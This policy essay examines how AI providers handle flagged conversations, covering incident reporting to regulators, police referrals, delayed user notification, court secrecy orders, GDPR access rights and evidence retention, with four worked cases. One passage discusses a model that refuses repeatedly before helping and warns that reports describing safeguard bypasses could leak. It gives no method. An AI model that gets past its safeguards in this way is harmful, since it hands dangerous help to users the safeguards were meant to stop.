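If the model had refused every question, the man would be just as dangerous, so the provider should still call the police. But the model would have contributed nothing to the attack, so the provider would have no incident to report in California, New York or the EU, even after 20 January. It could just count the flags in its yearly statistics.

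The difficult case is when a model refuses 40 times and helps on the 41st. The provider should treat this as help and also tell the regulator about the 40 refusals, because they show how long the user kept trying before the safeguard failed. Under the code, reports of serious incidents should already include data on connected near misses.

All these deadlines depend on when the company knew. If the nine flags had sat unread for three weeks, the provider could argue that it discovered nothing until the reviewer opened the account, and under California's wording that argument might succeed. The provider should still record when each flag was raised and when a person first read it, because after a death the first question will be how long the flags went unread.

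### Too many reports, or too few?

Companies worry that a low reporting threshold would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. California's emergency office seems to share this concern. It told Mission Local that under SB 53, companies aren't supposed to report every security breach. The CyberTipline illustrates the problem, since only about one report in 400 there is urgent.

The incident laws have produced little evidence so far, because California hasn't yet published its first summary. The little that is public suggests that too few incidents are reported. The hack of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, and outsiders had to uncover the wiki episode. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

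A regulator could set a much lower threshold for reporting and still handle the volume, as long as companies review their flags first. In the billion-user example, the detector flagged about 100,000 people, and 115 remained after a full investigation. If ten companies each sent a regulator all their raw flags once a year, the regulator would need more than 500 people to read the million cases at an hour each. One person could read the 1,150 cases that survived investigation in about eight months.

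That suggests California should change its law to require companies to report within 15 days whenever a reviewer confirms that a model gave expert-level help towards a weapon capable of killing many people, even if nobody has been hurt. It's much better to learn that a safeguard fails when the police catch a man in Antwerp in time than after an attack. Airlines report near misses for the same reason.

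Staffing would still be a problem. Reading a report is easy, but someone also has to work out whether the same trick works on other companies' models and warn those companies before the next user finds it. A small state office would struggle to do that for chemistry and hacking at once. Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early. One answer that needs little staff time is to have companies mark each report as urgent or routine, and to penalise those that keep getting it wrong.

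### Reports as evidence against the company

A company's lawyers will point out that an incident report is the company's signed description of its own failure. OpenAI's recent experience won't reassure them. After OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face hack, the California attorney general investigated, served a subpoena and then sued on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its products.

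But silence wouldn't have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had detected the hack and announced it first. The wiki episode became public because researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. If a victim, employee or hobbyist discovers an incident that a company has hidden, the company will have to explain both the incident and its silence. It also can't claim a constitutional right against self-incrimination in the United States, where only people have that right.

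Lawmakers could still reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly. US aviation rules bar the regulator from punishing pilots using reports they file with a confidential safety system, except for accidents and crimes. SB 53 gives companies no such protection. California could promise not to use a prompt, complete report as evidence in a penalty case, but still let itself prove the same facts from other records. It should keep the fine for failing to report, because otherwise a company could wait to see whether anyone noticed the incident.

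Leaks are a better reason for caution, particularly with biological and chemical weapons. A report that explains how a user got past the safeguards would help anyone who obtained it do the same, and under SB 53 it could pass through the governor's office, the legislature and several agencies. The exemption from public records requests doesn't protect it from hackers or a misdirected email. So the written report should describe what failed and how badly, and the working method should be shared only in conversation with the few officials who need to test it.

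## When duties to tell and to stay silent conflict

The provider has to call the police, keep the evidence, close the man's account and tell him why, all on the day its reviewer reads the Antwerp conversations. He may flee if he reads the explanation before the police find him. If he deletes his chats before the provider copies them, the police may have little evidence against him.

The company should therefore copy the evidence first, then call the police, restrict the account and notify the user, in that order. A prepared team can do this in an hour or so, and most users lose very little by hearing last. Deciding when to tell the user gets harder when somebody wants the company to stay silent for weeks, or when the user asks in the meantime what the company knows about them.

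### Notify, delay, then notify

Internet companies have long faced a similar problem when the police demand a customer's data. Many tell the customer before they hand anything over, unless the law forbids it or an emergency threatens someone's life, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *User Notifications* (2021). Another accepted exception is when notice would be futile, for example because a thief has taken over the account and would be the only person to read the message. When the law forbids notice, some companies tell the customer once the ban ends.

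The same practice would work for flags. The company would notify by default, delay only for a written reason, and notify once that reason no longer applies.

OpenAI (2026) follows most of this in its policy on government requests. It tells users before disclosing their data unless the law prohibits notice, and tells them afterwards if, for example, a court's secrecy order has expired. It may also withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. Anthropic makes a similar promise in its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, but the report doesn't mention telling users afterwards.

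The number of requests is growing fast:

| Requests to OpenAI | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309 requests, including 62 of the 75 for conversations but only one of the ten emergency requests. The 2026 figures, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, don't show how many requests led to disclosure. Anthropic provided data for nine of the 22 requests it received in the second half of 2025. Neither company's figures include how many users it notified or how many it has yet to notify.

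OpenAI's policy has two gaps that matter for flagged conversations. OpenAI promises late notice when a legal ban ends, but not when it chose to stay silent because of a danger that has since passed. The promise also covers only government demands, not referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

### Closing an account during a police inquiry

Suppose the company has investigated the novelist, wrongly concluded that she probably intends to kill someone, and referred her to the police. It can still send her a ban notice that states the rule she was judged to have broken, identifies the conversations and explains how to appeal, leaving out only the referral. US banks do much the same when they close an account after reporting a customer.

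If the police think a ban would alert the user, the company should delay the ban, because Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, where it applies, doesn't let the company ban the user first and give its reasons later. It could leave the account open for a few days and block only the dangerous answers. But if the police want the company to keep monitoring the user for them, the company should ask for a court order, so that the evidence is harder to challenge later.

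The novelist may also simply ask whether the company has reported her. The company shouldn't lie to her, and "we can't comment" would give the answer away if it told every other user "no". It should send everyone the same reply:

> While an inquiry may be open, we don't tell users whether we have contacted the police. If we have contacted them about you, we will tell you once it is safe and lawful.

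The second sentence commits the company to following up, so the 30-day limit on delayed notices should apply here too, with a fresh review before any extension. Once the police have cleared her, she should get a message like this:

> On 4 December 2026, we told the police that your conversations about a concert hall might describe a planned attack. We didn't tell you then because telling you could have interfered with their inquiry, which they closed on 9 January 2027. You can download what we sent them. If any of it is wrong, you can tell us and we will send them a correction.

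By then officers may have been to her house, but she still wouldn't know who had reported her or what they had sent. A company may reasonably worry that a violent user will come looking for its staff. It can leave out reviewers' names, and stay silent for longer if the user has made a specific threat. Reports of child sexual abuse material need separate legal advice, because US law limits who may see their contents.

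### When a court forbids notice

US investigators who demand a user's data can also ask a court to forbid the company from telling the user. According to Inside Privacy (2025), a legal blog, the court must agree if it finds "reason to believe" that notice would cause one of the harms listed in the Stored Communications Act, such as destroying evidence or intimidating witnesses. *NDO Fairness Act*, a summary from US Senator Coons's office, says these orders were meant for a small subset of investigations, but large technology companies now receive thousands a year.

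A company can challenge a secrecy order, but it must still hand over the data on time. Twitter, now X, held data back while it fought such an order, and a judge fined it $350,000 for the delay. The D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, upheld the fine.

X had more success in July 2025, when the same court struck down an order that imposed secrecy in advance on subpoenas prosecutors had not yet issued. A court has to decide whether secrecy is justified and can't leave that to the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* notes that the records explaining an order can stay sealed, so outsiders may never be able to check how well courts make this decision.

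Congress may shorten nondisclosure orders. In August 2026, the industry coalition Reform Government Surveillance welcomed the House of Representatives' third vote for a bill to tighten the rules on these orders, in *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026). The bill still needed the Senate's approval. As introduced, it would limit most orders to an initial 90 days, and orders in child sexual exploitation cases to an initial year, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *NDO Fairness Act*.

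A company can do some of this without a new law. It can put each order's expiry date in a calendar and send the notice that day unless a court has extended the order. It should also hide the order from its support staff so they can't reveal it by accident. If it was already about to close the account, it should ask the prosecutor or the court first, because a ban the day after a warrant arrives could reveal as much to the user as a notice would.

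### A user's right to see her flags

In the EU, the novelist can use her right of access under the GDPR without waiting for the company to tell her. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, says people should receive the actual data and "not just summaries".

That data includes other people's judgments. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), three Amsterdam legal scholars, argue in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* that the right covers a platform's assessments of a user's account and posts, as well as its logs. They wrote this expert opinion, unpaid, for Danny Mekić's case against X, and they point out that EU judges have treated doctors' diagnoses as their patients' data. By the same reasoning, the novelist could ask for both her score and the reviewer's note that nothing suggested fiction. The company normally has a month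 to answer, plus two more if the request is complex.

She may also have a right to an explanation. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's Court of Justice. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. The credit agency told her little more than that it had weighted some of her personal details equally, and claimed the rest was a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested her credit was good.

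The CJEU held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. An expert in the case had wanted her to receive the mathematical formula, but the judges said a complex formula wouldn't be a sufficient explanation. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This right covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A weaker answer to one question probably isn't significant enough, but an automatic pause on the account a novelist works from might be. The right usually wouldn't cover a ban that a human reviewer decided on. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. So a company whose reviewers approve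 every flag in ten seconds shouldn't assume that human review exempts its bans.

Telling a user what would have prevented the flag could also help someone evade the system, so the company can keep its answer broad, for example by saying that evidence that the user was writing a book would have made a difference. If the company believes that even this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the user sees. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled out national laws that refuse access in every case involving a trade secret.

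DigitalEurope (2022), a technology industry group, warned that access requests could expose how anti-fraud systems work. Irion and colleagues thought the risk was limited in Mekić's case, because X's notes show the results of its moderation and not the logic behind them. The Amsterdam appeal judges mostly agreed. ICTRecht reports that X couldn't explain how seeing the adult-content labels on his account would help Mekić get around its systems. It also reports that some of X's spam labels were already out of date.

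The scholars have the better argument when a single user files a request. Their argument is weaker for a fraud ring with 200 accounts, because the ring could file 200 requests and compare the answers. A company facing such a ring could point to the concrete risk that X failed to show.

An access request could also reveal a referral to the police. EU countries can restrict access by law to protect criminal investigations, and they can let a company keep quiet about the restriction if mentioning it would defeat the purpose. The company needs such a law because its own policy isn't enough, and an American secrecy order may not be enough either. At OpenAI, American secrecy orders should seldom conflict with EU access rights, because its Irish company serves users in most of Europe and foreign police generally have to go through Irish legal channels to get those users' data.

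OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 1,633,986 access requests worldwide in 2024. The company denied 534 of them and answered in under 72 hours on average, so software presumably handled nearly all of them without a lawyer. The count doesn't show whether the answers included flags. A company that adds flags to its automatic exports should make the software check for an open inquiry first, or it could send a suspect the referral.

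### Deletion promises and evidence

If the novelist used a temporary chat on 1 December, a company that deletes such chats after 30 days would erase it on 31 December. Police who received a referral on 4 December and returned with a warrant in January would find nothing. The novelist also couldn't retrieve the chatbot's replies if she needed them to defend herself.

The police can prevent this by asking for the data to be kept. OpenAI keeps data for up to 90 days after a valid request and will extend that by another 90, but warns that without a request it may not have the records. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. A company that makes a referral should put its own hold on the conversations the same day, without waiting to be asked.

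Civil lawsuits can override deletion promises too. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, even though those users had no connection with the dispute. The order lasted until that autumn.

The GDPR lets a company refuse to delete data that it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim, but not data that might be useful one day. So a hold on deletion should cover only the flagged conversations and enough context to understand them, and it should have an end date. The company can tell all its users in advance that deletion takes 30 days unless the law or an open safety case requires it to keep a chat, and can then refer a suspect to that same statement.

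### What to write down

An outsider can't judge a silence that left no trace. For each case that reaches a reviewer, the company should record

- what raised the flag and when, with the score and the version of the classifier;
- who reviewed it, and when they first opened it;
- what they decided and why, including any evidence of innocence;
- each person or body that the company told, what it told them and when;
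- anyone it decided not to tell, the reason, who approved the silence and when it must end;
- what happened next, such as an appeal, a reply from the police or a correction.

An auditor could use these records to work out how long flags go unread and how many decisions to stay silent are still in force after the reasons for them have ended. The auditor might find, for example, that 40 of 400 such decisions had passed their end dates without a review, which no one could learn from the company's published totals.

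When staff decide not to tell someone about a flagged conversation, they should record the reason at the time. After the X ruling, ICTRecht advised companies to keep a specific reason on file for everything they black out, rather than leave their lawyers to justify it if it is challenged. Reviewers should also assume that the user may one day read their notes.

The records are themselves sensitive, especially for people who did nothing wrong. Once the time for appeals has passed and no hold applies, the company can delete the conversation and the name and keep the rest for audits.

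### Four cases from flag to outcome

In the version of the novelist's case used here, she asks a chatbot about the door staff, and the reviewer can't see her chapters. A chemistry student uses a study app to ask how atropine counteracts pesticide poisoning, and a classifier sends the question to a weaker model. At 9:30 p.m., Maya, who is 15 and has linked her account to her mother's, writes about hurting herself. The fourth user, a paying API customer, is a fraud ring that poses as a budgeting app and writes phishing messages under 900 invented user IDs.

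| Decision | Novelist | Chemistry student | Maya | Fraud ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | Block the answer | Switch models | Show a crisis line and keep talking | Block the phishing requests |
| Human review | Within a day | Only after a complaint or a worrying pattern | Within minutes | Full investigation of the account |
| What the user hears | At once, that a check blocked the answer. Next day, a question about what she is writing. After her reply, the outcome | With the answer, a label naming the model and a link to report a mistake | At 9:40 p.m., that a reviewer is reading and may contact her mother | At closure, the broad rule and how to appeal |
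| App developer | None involved | Gets the request ID, category and model name at once, and shows the label | None involved | Is the suspect, so gets no advance warning |
| Family | Nobody | Nobody | Her mother at 9:40 p.m., without the chat. Her aunt instead if home isn't safe | Nobody |
| Police | No, unless something else suggests danger | No | Emergency services if the danger is immediate | Yes, before closure |
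| Regulator | Yearly totals | Yearly totals | Yearly count of crisis referrals where the law requires one | Yearly totals |
| Silence and its end | None | None | Her words stay private from her mother unless Maya shares them | The referral stays secret until the inquiry ends, with a review every 30 days |
| Records | Delete the chat from the case file once the appeal period ends | Keep the flag briefly for quality checks | Keep a restricted record that never counts against her | Hold the evidence until the police and courts have finished |

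Sensible companies could disagree about parts of every column. Asking the novelist what she is writing would warn her if she really were planning an attack. In the billion-user example, 72 of the 572 people left after the first review were real planners, and asking each of them would warn all 72. A more cautious company could investigate quietly first, but it would then search the accounts of 500 innocent people. A fair compromise would be to ask only when the reviewer already thinks the person is probably innocent.

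When the student's question is flagged, one company might switch models automatically, while another might pause and let the student choose. Which approach a company takes matters little as long as the student can see it. Having a person read every such question would be excessive, because the classifier mostly detects chemistry.

In Maya's case, companies might disagree about whether the danger leaves time for her to speak to her mother first. In Europe, a parent can also make a GDPR access request on a child's behalf, and might obtain the messages that the alert left out. The right of access belongs to Maya, so the company should ask her before it sends anything, and refuse if disclosure could put her in danger.

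The most serious disagreement is over the fraud ring. The police may ask the provider to keep serving the ring while they trace its members. If the ring sends 10,000 messages a day and one recipient in 2,000 loses $1,500, five people lose a total of $7,500 each day the provider waits, and 70 people lose $105,000 over two weeks. The ring could write its own messages without the model, so cutting it off wouldn't prevent all of that loss. But if the provider kept writing them, it would be knowingly helping to defraud people. It should stop answering the phishing requests at once, even if it agrees to leave the account open for another day or two.

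The provider may not be able to give the police much at first. The emergency exception in US law covers danger to life but not financial loss, and outside emergencies OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives conversations to US police. Another exception, for protecting the provider's own rights or property, might apply if the ring paid with stolen cards. Otherwise the provider can describe the scheme in general terms, preserve the evidence and wait for the warrant, which may well come with a court order not to tell the customer.
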